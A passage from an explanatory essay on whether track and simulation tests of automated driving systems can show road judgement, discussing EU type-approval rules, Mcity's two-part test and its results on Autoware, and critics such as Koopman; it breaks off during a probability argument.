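# Whether closed-course and simulated driving tests validate road judgement in automated vehicles

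## What the tests are and what road judgement means

An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that does the whole driving task within stated conditions, with no human supervising. Waymo's driverless taxis use one. Developers test these systems in computer simulation, on closed tracks and on public roads, and European authorities use all three when deciding whether to approve a vehicle. People in the field disagree about how much a pass in simulation or on a track shows. It plainly shows something about braking and steering, but it is less clear whether it shows anything about judgement, meaning roughly what a careful driver uses on a street full of schoolchildren.

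### How an automated driving system drives

In the EU, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the type-approval law for driverless vehicles, defines the driving task to include steering, accelerating and braking, watching the road and responding to events on it, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others. It excludes choosing the destination and the timing of the trip. An ADS does all this inside its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its makers designed it for. That domain might be a few city districts in any weather except snow, or a single parking garage.

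Engineers usually split the driving task into stages. Perception software uses signals from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance by laser) to identify nearby objects. Localisation works out the vehicle's position. Prediction estimates where each road user will be over the next few seconds, planning chooses a path and speed, and control turns the plan into steering, braking and throttle commands. This cycle repeats many times a second. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 235 studies, contrasts this modular design with end-to-end designs, in which a learned network replaces some or all of the stages and goes from sensor data to driving decisions or commands. In a modular system, an engineer can check whether perception detected a cyclist and whether prediction showed her turning left. A fully end-to-end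 network may not produce these intermediate results, leaving testers to judge it mostly by how the vehicle behaves.

A driver assistance system may use sensors similar to those of an automated vehicle, but it steers or brakes while a human remains responsible for watching the road. SAE International, an engineering standards body, ranks driving automation in six levels from none to full. The UN rules on driver control assistance, published on EUR-Lex, the European Union's law database, put those systems at level 2, while Waymo's system is level 4. Results for one kind are weak evidence about the other, because in a level 2 car the human is supposed to supply the judgement.

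### Three places to test

*Industry Best Practices in Robotics Software Engineering* (Bocchino, Nordmann and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo divides testing among closed courses, public roads and simulation. Engineers use closed courses to stage complex and rare situations safely. Driving on public roads exposes situations that nobody had thought to stage, which engineers can then recreate on the track. It also provides recordings for checking the simulator. Simulation provides volume. Waymo ran each candidate software release through millions of miles of stored driving, partly to make sure that it had not lost any of the previous version's abilities.

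Simulated tests differ mainly in whether the software's actions change the scene. In open-loop evaluation they do not. The tester compares the software's planned path with the recorded driving at one moment, then moves on to the next recorded moment. If the plan drifts 20 cm towards the kerb, it scores a 20 cm error and the software starts again from the recorded position. In closed-loop simulation, the vehicle is now 20 cm nearer the kerb, the next simulated camera image reflects that, and the software has to recover. Simulated traffic can also respond, so a closed-loop run can reveal that braking hard for no reason gets the vehicle hit from behind. Bocchino and colleagues describe how Waymo used both methods on its recordings, with open loop for quick comparison with a reference response and closed loop for judging the quality and safety of the driving. Closed-loop simulation requires a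 model of how other drivers react, and that model may be wrong.

A closed-course test puts the real vehicle, with its own sensors and brakes, on a private track. For safety, the crew uses soft dummies on motorised platforms instead of live pedestrians. The European Commission allows these substitutes provided they match real road users in the respects relevant to the sensors. In one of its listed tests, a pedestrian dummy crosses the lane at 5 km/h as the vehicle approaches; in another, a cyclist dummy does so at 15 km/h. The crew then repeats the run with different values, which the approval authority chooses. The dummy usually follows a programmed path, so it does not hesitate, wave the car through or change its mind as a person might.

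The same law assigns lane keeping, lane changes, collision avoidance and cut-ins to track tests, and responses to junctions and national traffic rules to road tests. Approval cannot be based on simulation alone.

Tests that mix real and simulated parts are also common. In a vehicle-in-the-loop test, a real car drives on a track while its software receives data from partly or wholly virtual surroundings. A track test with dummies is also mixed, because the car is real but the people are simulated. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore classify each part of a test separately as real or simulated: the road, the other road users, the sensing, the positioning, the vehicle's motion and the onboard computer.

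### From a description to a test case

A scenario is a description of a traffic situation. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) proposed three levels of description, because safety experts need to discuss scenarios in ordinary language and test equipment needs exact values. A car cutting in from the next lane shows how one level leads to another. The numbers are illustrative.

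| Level | What it contains | The cut-in |
|---|---|---|
| Functional scenario | A description in words | A slower car moves from the next lane into the space ahead of the ADS vehicle |
| Logical scenario | A range for each quantity | Speed difference 10 to 60 km/h, gap 5 to 60 m |
| Concrete scenario | One value for each quantity | Speed difference 40 km/h, gap 20 m |
| Test case | A concrete scenario with a criterion for passing | The same numbers, and the ADS vehicle must avoid a collision |

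*On-Demand Scenario Generation for Testing Automated Driving Systems* (2025) represents a logical scenario as a set of pairs $(\psi_i, [a_i, b_i])$, each a parameter with its permitted range. A concrete scenario replaces every range with a single value $x_i$ inside it. Real test files hold more than two parameters. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021), which turns recorded motorway driving into simulator files, specifies both vehicles' initial speeds, the initial distance between them and the distance at which the cut-in begins. Some later work also adds a level between the verbal description and the logical scenario. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC* (Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) uses "abstract" scenarios, which restate the verbal description in a formal language that a computer can process.

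The pass criterion comes last, and it can be quite exact. For cut-ins, the European Commission works with time to collision, the time before two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed speed. The clock starts when the other car is more than 30 cm into the lane. The ADS must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision is above a threshold, provided the other car was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. The published thresholds match a simple braking formula:

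$$TTC = \frac{v_{rel}}{2\beta} + \rho + \frac{\tau}{2}$$

Here $v_{rel}$ is the speed difference, $\beta$ the maximum deceleration (6 m/s² for most vehicles), $\rho$ the delay before braking starts (0.1 s) and $\tau$ the time the brakes take to reach full force (0.3 s). At a speed difference of 40 km/h, or 11.1 m/s, the threshold is 1.18 seconds. The ADS must therefore avoid a crash if the gap is 20 m (1.8 seconds to collision), but not if it is 10 m (0.9 seconds). For a shuttle with standing passengers, who would fall if it braked hard, the law sets $\beta$ at only 2.4 m/s², which raises the threshold to 2.47 seconds. The shuttle is then not required to avoid a crash in the 20 m cut-in, although an ordinary car is.

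Even carefully set ranges contain infinitely many concrete scenarios, so testers can run only a sample. Menzel and colleagues recommended choosing representative values and combining them, but they noted that the systematic methods available at the time for doing this gave no way to tell how much coverage was enough.

### Mechanical skill and road judgement

Mechanical skill means controlling the vehicle and responding correctly to familiar, clearly presented situations. Road judgement means anticipating hazards, inferring other people's intentions, departing from routine when following it would cause harm, and falling back safely when unsure. Both terms describe what the vehicle does on the road, so they apply whether or not its software understands anything.

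Suppose a ball rolls out from between two parked vans on a residential street. Braking for the ball or steering round it takes mechanical skill, but slowing down because a child may be running after it takes judgement, since no child is visible yet. By the braking figures above, a car needs about 19.5 m to stop from 50 km/h and about 8 m from 30 km/h. If a child then appears 15 m ahead, a car that has already slowed to 30 km/h stops about 7 m short, while a car still doing 50 km/h hits the child at about 27 km/h, even if its sensors and brakes work perfectly.

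That second car could still meet a legal minimum. When a pedestrian hidden from view crosses in front of the vehicle, the European Commission requires the ADS to cut the impact speed by at least 20 km/h, and this one cut it by about 23. The Commission's list of track tests includes balls, both as obstacles in the lane and as objects near a crossing pedestrian dummy, but an ADS could pass those tests by reacting to whatever is in front of it. But the Commission also wants tests to confirm "reasonable cooperative and anticipatory behaviour" in situations such as merging into dense traffic or driving near vulnerable road users.

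The other abilities are also ordinary. A cyclist who glances over her shoulder probably means to move out. A driver who meets a fallen tree may have to cross a solid line to get past it, which would normally be wrong. Falling back safely is perhaps the least obvious of the four. European law provides for a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings the vehicle to a stop in a safe condition. Carrying out the stop takes mechanical skill, but recognising when to stop takes judgement, especially when no component has failed and the scene makes no sense. Stopping whenever the situation is unclear is not a solution, because the Commission's tests also have to confirm that the vehicle does not block the lane with too many such stops.

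European law makes a similar but not identical distinction. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which amended the earlier law in March, separates operational functions (moment-to-moment control of the vehicle's motion) from tactical functions (perceiving the surroundings and planning, deciding on and executing manoeuvres). Most judgement is tactical, but so are many routine decisions. For example, overtaking a tractor on an empty straight road is a tactical decision that a system can get right by following a rule.

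### What "validate" requires

Engineers often use "validate" narrowly. The European Commission defines validating a simulation model as determining how accurately it represents the real world for its intended uses. A claim that tests validate road judgement requires more than that and depends on four questions.

1. Does the test result hold for the real vehicle? The reality gap is the difference between what happens in a simulated test and in the corresponding real one, and Lambertenghi and colleagues describe two ways in which it can spoil a verdict. A simulator that is gentler than reality gives false confidence, because real failures never show up in it. A simulator can also produce false alarms, failures that do not recur in reality, and engineers then spend their time on faults in the simulator. Track tests have a smaller version of the problem, since a foam car has to look like a car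 to a radar.

2. Do the cases represent the road? *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) drew on drone recordings of more than 100,000 vehicles and found 2,992 cut-ins. The study kept 362 of them, about 12 per cent, in which the car cutting in was at least 5 per cent slower than the car behind and less than two seconds ahead of it. That is a sensible way to find demanding cases. But the selected cases no longer show how often each kind of cut-in happens, and the recordings hold only what took place while a drone was overhead.

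3. Does the task call for judgement? A system with good sensors, quick brakes and a rule about time to collision can pass the cut-in test described above. To test judgement, a case has to be one in which a prompt reaction comes too late, as with the child behind the van, or in which the routine response is the wrong one.

4. Do scores predict results in service? This is predictive validity: whether the systems that score better in tests go on to have, say, lower crash rates. No amount of care in designing a test can answer it without records from the road. In FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), Stefano Ammirati of the international motoring federation wrote that "the true test of these systems will come from operational experience".

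A test that does well on one question may do badly on another. A track test of a real car may predict very well how that car brakes for a dummy, yet require no judgement. A simulation full of ambiguous human behaviour might require a lot of judgement but model that behaviour inaccurately.

There are three competing views of how much the tests can establish. The first is that a sufficiently well-designed test can certify that an ADS is competent to drive. Researchers at Mcity, the University of Michigan's closed test site, intend their test to do this. The second is that these tests measure mechanical skill and not judgement, however many of them a system passes. The third is that test results count only as part of a safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that a system is acceptably safe, and that the system's makers must then check this case against experience on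 the road. The UN regulations of June 2026 are closest to the third view. According to the co-chair of their drafting group, in a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, they rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests.

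## The case that a well-designed test can show competence

*Self-driving cars should be required to pass a driver's test like humans* (Krisher, 2024) reported that Henry Liu, who directs Mcity, had called for a national test in the United States. An ADS would have to pass it before using public roads, just as new drivers have to pass a test before they drive alone. His examples of what it should cover were modest: turning left at a junction without a green arrow, halting at a stop sign, and yielding to a small pedestrian. Liu argued that a company confident enough to deploy widely would find such a test "small cake", while a poorly performing vehicle would stay off the road. He accepted that no test could prevent every crash.

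The proposal in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) addresses a gap in US regulation, under which manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the government investigates only after something serious has happened. It starts with ordinary driving because, in research the paper cites, more than 90 per cent of crashes involving automated vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. Most driving also happens in ordinary conditions, so the figure does not show that ordinary driving is especially risky, but a test limited to rare events would miss many of the situations in which crashes happen.

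### From a track exam to a two-part test

Mcity first proposed an exam in January 2019, ten months after an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Arizona. *Mcity ABC Test* (Peng, 2019) described three parts, whose initials gave the exam its name. Accelerated evaluation focused on car following, lane changes and left turns, with surrounding drivers more aggressive than usual. Behaviour competence was a list of 50 scenarios, which Mcity cut to 35 that suited its track and to 16 for slow shuttles. Corner cases put the vehicle at the edge of its operational design domain, for example at top speed with the worst possible view and a pedestrian running into the road.

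The ABC Test took place entirely on the track. Peng left simulation out because developers use incompatible simulators and guard their software closely. The examiner would draw each case's speeds and distances at random so that nobody could tune a vehicle to known values, but every vehicle would get the same number of easy and hard cases. Peng also wanted vehicles to show "roadmanship", which comes close to road judgement and means driving that is neither too aggressive nor too timid by human standards. But he thought the idea was still too vague to measure, and put avoiding harm first.

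Mcity later added simulation. Michigan Engineering's *Automated shuttle planned for Detroit starts safety testing at Mcity* (2023) described a two-part Mcity Safety Assessment Program that a shuttle was about to take. The Driver Licensing Test checks basic competence in known scenarios, and the Driving Intelligence Test exposes the vehicle to dangerous traffic. The version of the second test that Liu and his colleagues later developed also estimates how often the vehicle would crash. They reported both methods and a first set of results in 2025, then split a revised version into two papers in October 2026. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers the method, and *Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers the results. The revision renames the licensing test the Behavioral Competency Test.

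The examiners don't need access to the vehicle's software in either part, so an outside body could test competing companies' vehicles in the same way without learning their secrets.

### How the Driver Licensing Test works

The researchers chose 14 scenarios for city streets with a 30 mph limit, in daylight and dry weather. In some, another road user creates the problem, for instance by cutting in or crossing away from a marked crossing. In others, the ADS must perform a manoeuvre, such as an unprotected left turn, or obey a traffic light. Liu and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the 14 represented 71.5 per cent of crashes. The revision gives 63.3 per cent, based on all crashes reported in Washtenaw County, Michigan, in 2021.

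Both percentages describe broad types of crash. Because one scenario has a car turn left across the vehicle's path, all angle and left-turn crashes count as covered, including those on ice or at a blind corner, which the scenario does not recreate. The researchers do not claim to have covered city driving. They chose the 14 scenarios to demonstrate the method on a limited budget, and others can add more.

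The next step is to find out how each scenario unfolds in real traffic. For the cut-in, the researchers extracted 11,701 examples from Argoverse 2, a public collection of recorded traffic. They reduced each one to how far ahead the other car was and how much slower it was going when it started to move sideways. In the test, the other car follows a smooth curve into the lane at constant speed and does not react to the ADS. Real drivers do react, but a fixed manoeuvre is much easier to repeat with a robot platform on a track.

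The researchers then grade each case by the braking needed to avoid a collision. A simplified formula gives the idea. If the closing speed is $\Delta v$ and the gap is $d$, the ADS has to lose all of its closing speed within the gap, which takes a deceleration of

$$a = \frac{(\Delta v)^2}{2d}$$

If a car cuts in 20 m ahead while travelling 40 km/h (11.1 m/s) slower, the ADS must brake at $11.1^2 / (2 \times 20)$, or about 3.1 m/s², to avoid hitting it. A 10 m gap requires 6.2 m/s², and a 5 m gap requires 12.3 m/s², which is more than an ordinary car's tyres can deliver on a dry road. The formula assumes that the brakes work instantly. A half-second delay uses up 5.6 m of the 20 m gap and raises the required braking to 4.3 m/s².

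The risk level depends on how often human drivers in the recordings braked that hard.

| Risk level | Share of recorded drivers who braked at least that hard |
|---|---|
| Trivial | More than 80 per cent |
| Low | 10 to 80 per cent |
| Medium | 1 to 10 per cent |
| High | Less than 1 per cent |
| Infeasible | None |

If 4 drivers in 100 had braked at 3.1 m/s² or harder, the 20 m cut-in would count as medium risk. The examiners leave out trivial and infeasible cases and sample the rest, more densely where the risk is higher. Since "infeasible" means beyond what the recorded drivers did, the test never requires a vehicle to perform much better than the best of those drivers.

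Liu and colleagues generalise from the cases they run by assuming that a vehicle that passes one case will probably pass others with similar values. A pass on a harder case covers a smaller range of similar cases. When the passes cover enough of the whole range, the vehicle is certified at a stated confidence level, with a target of 95 per cent. For cut-ins this took 36 cases. The 95 per cent depends on the assumption about similar cases and is not a measured success rate. In the cut-in example, the researchers set to 1 the probability that no hidden failure lies close to a passed case. Peng had given a reason to be wary of this assumption in 2019, writing that sensors, perception software and computing load interact in ways that can make an automated vehicle's responses vary a great deal, and that nobody knows in advance in which scenarios they will.

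The examiners run each case three times, and a collision in any run fails the whole test. The revised version has 14 scenarios containing 783 cases, or 2,349 runs. A vehicle with a 1 in 3,400 chance of crashing in each run would have only an even chance of completing them all without a collision, and many of these runs are much harder than everyday driving. But three runs per case can easily miss an intermittent fault. A fault that appears in one out of ten runs of a particular case will go undetected about 73 per cent of the time.

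The revision also grades how cautiously the vehicle behaves when it does not crash, on a scale from aggressive to ultra-conservative. Braking late for a pedestrian counts as a weakness because it frightens people and makes them hesitate. Braking much earlier or harder than other drivers expect also counts as a weakness, because the car behind may hit the vehicle. The scale is intended to measure part of what Peng meant by roadmanship. But the certificate still depends only on collisions, so a vehicle that unnerves other road users could still earn it.

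### How the Driving Intelligence Test works

The licensing test stages one encounter at a time, while in the Driving Intelligence Test the ADS drives full laps of a simulated Mcity among many other vehicles, and encounters arise from the traffic.

To build that traffic, the researchers started with standard models of how people follow other cars and change lanes, fitted to recorded US driving. Simulated drivers of this kind never crash, so the researchers gave each one a small chance, at every time step, of temporarily ignoring one of its six nearest neighbours. A driver who does so may cut in dangerously, run a red light or enter a roundabout without yielding. The researchers adjusted the chance of each kind of error until the simulated crashes resembled Michigan's in type and location. The simulated drivers then had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in five years of Michigan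 records.

The researchers had already tuned the error rates to Michigan crash data, so the match mainly shows that the tuning worked. Liu and colleagues also had no real measurements of traffic density, speeds or waits at traffic lights to compare with the simulation.

In traffic like this, an ADS as safe as an average driver would crash about once in 333,000 miles, so estimating its crash rate by ordinary driving would take an enormous distance. The researchers shorten the test by making dangerous events more frequent. At each moment, the software identifies the vehicle that poses the greatest risk to the ADS by multiplying the natural probability of each manoeuvre a vehicle might make by the chance that the manoeuvre would lead to a crash. It then raises the probability of the dangerous manoeuvre by a factor of up to 3,000, capping it at 1 in 10 at junctions and 1 in 100 elsewhere. The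 other vehicles continue to behave naturally.

A raw count of crashes would now make the ADS look far too dangerous. Importance sampling, a standard statistical technique, corrects for this by giving each lap a weight:

$$\text{crash rate} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,C_i$$

Here $n$ is the number of laps, and $C_i$ is 1 if lap $i$ ended in a crash and 0 otherwise. $P(x_i)$ is the probability of that lap's events in natural traffic, and $q(x_i)$ is their probability in the altered traffic. Manoeuvres that the software did not change have the same probability in both, so they cancel out.

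Suppose a driver naturally runs a particular red light in front of the ADS once in 300,000 laps, and the test raises this to once in 100. Each lap in which it happens then gets a weight of 1/3,000. In 3,000 laps, the ADS meets about 30 of these drivers. If it hits 9 of them, the weighted total is 9/3,000, or 0.003 crashes, and dividing by 3,000 laps gives one crash per million laps. Calculating the rate directly gives the same result, because an event that happens once in 300,000 laps and causes a crash 30 per cent of the time produces one crash per million laps. In unaltered traffic, the researchers would have needed about a million laps to see one such crash.

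### What the tests found in Autoware

Liu and colleagues ran both tests on Autoware.Universe, an open-source level 4 ADS. They chose it because it is available to researchers, and they acknowledge that it may not drive as well as commercial systems such as Waymo's. They bypassed its perception software and gave it the exact position of every surrounding object, so its crashes in simulation mainly reflect how it used correct information rather than how well its cameras or lidar worked.

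Autoware passed 6 of the 14 scenarios in 2025, and again 6 of 14 in the revised test.

| Scenario | Liu and colleagues, 2025: cases with a collision | Liu and colleagues, 2026: runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in | 14 of 46 | 0% |
| Following a car | 0 of 40 | 0% |
| Car going the same way drifts into the lane | 7 of 46 | 0% |
| Oncoming car drifts into the lane | 51 of 51 | 71% |
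| Another car turns left across its path | 21 of 57 | 56% |
| ADS makes an unprotected left turn | 0 of 53 | 3% |
| Another car turns right into its path | 39 of 72 | 3% |
| ADS turns right | 11 of 37 | 32% |
| Pedestrian crosses away from a crossing | 26 of 33 | 79% |
| Pedestrian crosses at a crossing | 0 of 50 | 0% |
| ADS joins a roundabout | 0 of 40 | 7% |
| Another car joins a roundabout ahead of it | 55 of 74 | 46% |
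| Stopped car partly blocks the lane | 0 of 84 | 0% |
| Traffic light | 0 of 40 | 0% |

Autoware failed the same number of scenarios in both versions, but not the same ones. It went from failing to passing on cut-ins and on cars drifting in from the same direction, and from passing to failing on unprotected left turns and joining a roundabout. The two versions therefore give opposite answers about whether Autoware can handle a cut-in. The researchers had also revised some of the cases, reducing cut-ins from 46 to 36 and increasing unprotected left turns from 53 to 91. The new cases could explain some of the changes in results, and so could changes to Autoware or the simulator. Small differences matter because one collision is enough to fail, and Autoware failed the unprotected left turn on seven crashes in 273 runs.

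Some of the failures were mechanical. In one case a car turned left across Autoware's path, and avoiding it required braking at more than 4.3 m/s². Autoware started braking within a second but never braked harder than 3 m/s².

The pedestrian results look more like a failure of judgement. Autoware hit nobody at marked crossings, but in 2025 it hit the pedestrian in 26 of 33 cases elsewhere. In one of these, the pedestrian was 14.7 m away at the start, which the researchers classed as low risk, but Autoware braked only when it was very close. The researchers concluded that it failed to recognise a pedestrian's intention to cross where there was no marked crossing. It had the same brakes and exact information about the pedestrian's position in both scenarios. The cases were not identical, so this is not a controlled comparison, but mechanical skill alone does not easily explain the difference.

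In about 3,500 laps of the Driving Intelligence Test, Autoware had an estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, or roughly one every 330 miles. That is about 1,000 times the human rate in the Michigan data. The estimate excludes laps in which the vehicle got stuck, so it does not measure how often Autoware blocked the road.

A vehicle this bad does not really need importance sampling, because it would crash often enough in unaltered traffic. The technique matters most for a vehicle about as safe as a human driver, and the Autoware trial could not show how well it works in that case. Liu and colleagues rely instead on theoretical analysis in earlier research.

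### The right-of-way failure

The simulated laps also exposed three faults that nobody had written into a scenario. One was a software bug that made Autoware plan a new path and then freeze if another car edged slightly towards it while entering a small roundabout. This happened only when the two vehicles were in a particular position relative to each other, and Autoware's developers fixed the bug after the researchers reported it. The discovery supports running thousands of unscripted laps, but it also counts against the assumption behind the licensing test's confidence level, because a tiny change in position was enough to turn normal driving into failure.

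Another fault was in prediction. Autoware had a green light for a left turn, but it stopped in the junction for a car approaching a red light on the cross street. Autoware's prediction software did not use the state of the traffic lights, so it predicted that the car would keep going. Autoware's manual lists this as a known limitation.

The fault most relevant to judgement concerned right of way. When Autoware had priority, it did not yield to an aggressive driver approaching from a lower-priority side, and responded only once the other car was in its path. This led to repeated crashes at roundabouts, where Autoware kept circulating as another driver approached the entry with no sign of stopping. Liu and colleagues call the behaviour understandable, because Autoware was legally in the right, but rigid. They write that a vehicle should take more care when another driver shows no intention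 of stopping.

This is probably the best evidence that a test can examine judgement. A careful driver gives up priority when insisting on it would cause a crash, which is a clear case of departing from routine when routine would do harm. Autoware lacked that ability, and the test showed this without any access to its software. The licensing test gave similar evidence. In 2025, Autoware crashed in 55 of 74 cases when another car joined a roundabout ahead of it.

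A vehicle without this fault may still lack good judgement. The simulated driver who causes the crash has usually failed to notice the ADS, but a real driver approaching a roundabout fast may be about to brake, or may be bluffing to make the other car give way. An ADS could avoid many of the simulated crashes by slowing whenever a car approached quickly, without telling these drivers apart. The revised test's grades for caution might reflect some of the unnecessary braking, but they belong to the licensing part, where the other car follows a fixed plan. The test is therefore better at detecting a lack of caution than at confirming that a vehicle interprets other drivers' behaviour well.

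### Trials with real cars

Liu's group ran both tests on the Mcity track, mainly to show that it could be done. For the licensing test they used a Tesla Model 3 with version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving, a driver assistance system despite its name. The car drove at about 20 mph and faced two of the scenarios that Autoware had failed in simulation: a car turning left across its path, and a child crossing away from a marked crossing. The other car and the child were dummies on robot platforms low enough for a car to drive over. The platforms adjusted their movement to the Tesla's so that each run began with the intended distance and speed.

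The Tesla avoided a collision in all ten cases. There were five for each scenario, with at least one at every risk level. The car used its own sensors, which makes this a more complete test than Autoware's simulated runs. Ten cases are very few, though. A car that failed one such case in five would still pass ten in a row about 11 per cent of the time. The result also applies to driver assistance rather than to an ADS.

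For the Driving Intelligence Test, a Lincoln MKZ running Autoware drove vehicle-in-the-loop laps, with virtual traffic on an otherwise empty track. As in simulation, the researchers gave it the positions of other vehicles directly, and it again crashed in a variety of ways. In one crash, the Lincoln was crossing a junction on a green light when a virtual car ran the red light from the side. The Lincoln slowed but still hit it. Liu and colleagues judged that a more proactive response could have avoided the collision, so the weakness they had found at simulated roundabouts seems to persist when Autoware drives a real vehicle.

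Results for commercial driverless vehicles are much less detailed. Liu and Greg McGuire, Mcity's managing director, wrote in The Hill's *Autonomous vehicles should have to pass a driver's test* that they had put a range of commercial systems through the licensing test and found several deficiencies that required software changes. They gave no names or figures. By then the programme had grown to roughly 50 tests.

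This evidence is better grounds for failing a vehicle than for passing one. Autoware failed, and the researchers could identify the causes and, in one case, get the problem fixed. The Tesla attempted only 2 of the 14 scenarios. The trials therefore don't show whether passing every scenario would predict good judgement on the road.

### What a national test would involve

Liu's requests to government have varied in strength. In the interview with Krisher, he wanted a federal requirement, or perhaps a voluntary test. In the opinion piece, he and McGuire described manufacturers passing the tests and then certifying themselves. In February 2026, he asked a House of Representatives subcommittee for research money. According to Mcity (2026), he testified that the science of validating AI safety remained underdeveloped and that his proposed programme would not regulate the technology. The same week,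 a different House committee voted 12–11 to advance the Self Drive Act. According to Smart Cities Dive (2026), the act would set federal rules for automated vehicles and limit state and city authority over them.

The fullest version of the proposal is a letter to the US Department of Transportation from the university's Transportation Research Institute, which Liu also directs. In it, UMTRI (2025) argued that passing or failing a checklist is not enough for systems built on AI, because the same system may behave differently in the same situation. The institute wanted examiners to report risk as a rate, such as hazardous conflicts per mile, with a margin of uncertainty. A certificate would cover only the operational design domain in which the vehicle was tested. New software, new sensors or a retrained model would trigger a review and fresh tests.

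UMTRI's proposal is more demanding than the comparison with a driving licence suggests. A person who passes a driving test once may then drive for decades, including in unfamiliar cities and in snow. Under the proposal, an ADS that had passed in Phoenix would need further evidence for Boston, and might have to retake the test after an update. These conditions strengthen the case for testing, because it no longer relies on one good performance to show a general ability to drive, but they also make the exam a smaller part of the scheme.

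### Events missing from the traffic model

The main objection to the Driving Intelligence Test is that the researchers call its crash estimate "unbiased". Reweighting removes the distortion they introduced by making dangerous events more common, but it cannot remove errors in the traffic model, because the natural probabilities in the formula come from that model.

If the model gives zero probability to a police officer waving cars through a red light, the simulator never produces that situation, and an ADS that would drive at the officer scores the same as one that would obey. The estimate will also be off if the model includes an event at the wrong frequency. In the earlier example, if drivers really ran the red light ten times as often as the model assumed, they would cause ten crashes per million laps, but the estimate would still be one.

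Matching crash records is not enough to show that a simulator is realistic, because those records only show where human drivers crash. Two drivers who meet in a narrow street usually work out who goes first with a wave or a flash of the headlights. They rarely crash, so a simulator could leave out this exchange and still match the records almost perfectly. An automated driving system that cannot take part in the exchange might block the street or pull out at the wrong moment.

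Liu and colleagues accept the condition. They state that an estimate is unbiased only if the behaviour and the dangerous events in the simulation both match real driving data, and that researchers have yet to simulate realistic human behaviour over long periods. They propose to keep improving the traffic model. The reweighting works with any model that supplies probabilities, so a better one, perhaps learned directly from recordings, can replace the present one. For events too rare to appear in ordinary recordings, UMTRI proposed a National Corner-Case Registry, which would collect near misses from vehicles and roadside sensors in a standard form that testers could recreate.

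A registry of near misses would help, because they are far more common than crashes. But it could supply an event only after that event, or something like it, had happened within range of a sensor, so the test would still omit dangers that had not yet been recorded. Leaving dangerous events out of an otherwise accurate model makes a vehicle look safer than it is. Autoware's crash rate would therefore have been as bad or worse with the missing events included, and the finding against it still holds. A finding that a vehicle drove as well as a human would be less secure, because events nobody had modelled might overturn it.

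## The case that tests measure skill and not judgement

Most critics of the driving-test proposal accept that a vehicle that fails a fair test should stay off the road, but they dispute what a pass shows. The most persistent of them is Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University. In *A driver test for self driving cars* (2016), he wrote that a functional test can at most prove a system unsafe, if something goes wrong during the test. He thought that completing the exam without a crash would be an impressive technical achievement, but not the same as being safe.

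His objections and those of other critics come down to three arguments.

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Maturity | A licence test samples a few skills. The examiner infers the rest because the candidate is a person of a certain age. Nobody has shown that a machine with the same skills has the rest. | A pass shows only that the machine has the sampled skills. |
| Preparation | A developer who knows the exam can prepare for its particular content. This can produce a pass without the general ability. | A pass on a known exam is weak evidence of the general ability. |
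| Novelty | Judgement includes coping with situations that nobody foresaw. A list written beforehand holds only situations that somebody foresaw. | Passing everything on the list does not show that ability. |

### Why a short test is enough for people

Licence tests for human drivers check rather little. Michael Sivak and Brandon Schoettle, who favoured testing automated vehicles too, said in the University of Michigan's *Driver's licenses for self-driving cars?* that most of these tests cover eyesight, knowledge of the rules, and skill in coordinating eyes, hands and feet. But licensing authorities also set a minimum age, and Koopman knew of no US state that would give a 12-year-old even a learner's permit, however well the child drove.

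In *Using a Driving Test as a Safety Metric (Metrics Episode 4)* (2020), Koopman described showing a birth certificate as a part of the exam that people overlook. Being a 16-year-old human serves as evidence of abilities that the examiner never checks, such as reasoning about consequences, improvising, and becoming more cautious when a situation turns unpredictable. Koopman considers machine-learning systems notoriously bad at recognizing when they are in situations they can't handle.

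The philosophers London and Danks similarly wrote in *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) that a licence test assumes a person's performance on a simple course reveals enough about how they will drive in arbitrary real-world conditions. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) adds that regulators will have to assess qualities such as common sense and self-preservation explicitly in software, even where they never assess them in people.

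Human licensing does not set a high standard of judgement, though. *Hands Off* (Cummings, 2016), US Senate committee testimony by Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who studies automation, includes an earlier article she wrote with Jason Ryan. The article cites insurance-industry figures that teenagers are three times more likely to crash than drivers aged 20 or over, yet society still licenses teenagers. The maturity argument can still hold, because it requires only a minimum of understanding, not good driving. Nearly every 16-year-old knows that a child may follow a ball into the road. Examiners have decades of experience with people to support that assumption, but no comparable experience with machines.

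More evidence could fill that gap. If regulators tested many systems and those that passed went on to drive well, examiners could rely on the test without deciding whether a machine can be mature. Koopman proposes a different substitute for being 16, which is proof that the developers followed a rigorous engineering process. This is a sensible requirement for any software that can kill people, but it may not measure judgement either. A carefully built car could still be unable to recognise a scene that makes no sense if its specification did not require that ability.

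The same premise can also lead to more testing. *From driverless dilemmas to more practical commonsense tests for automated vehicles* agrees that automated vehicles should probably not be presumed to have common sense, as people are, and examines how to test for it.

### Preparing for a known exam

The preparation argument concerns the strength of evidence, so a little probability helps. Let $J$ mean that a system has good general judgement. A pass changes the odds of $J$ as follows:

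$$\frac{P(J \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{not } J \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(J)}{P(\text{not } J)} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid J)}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{not } J)}$$

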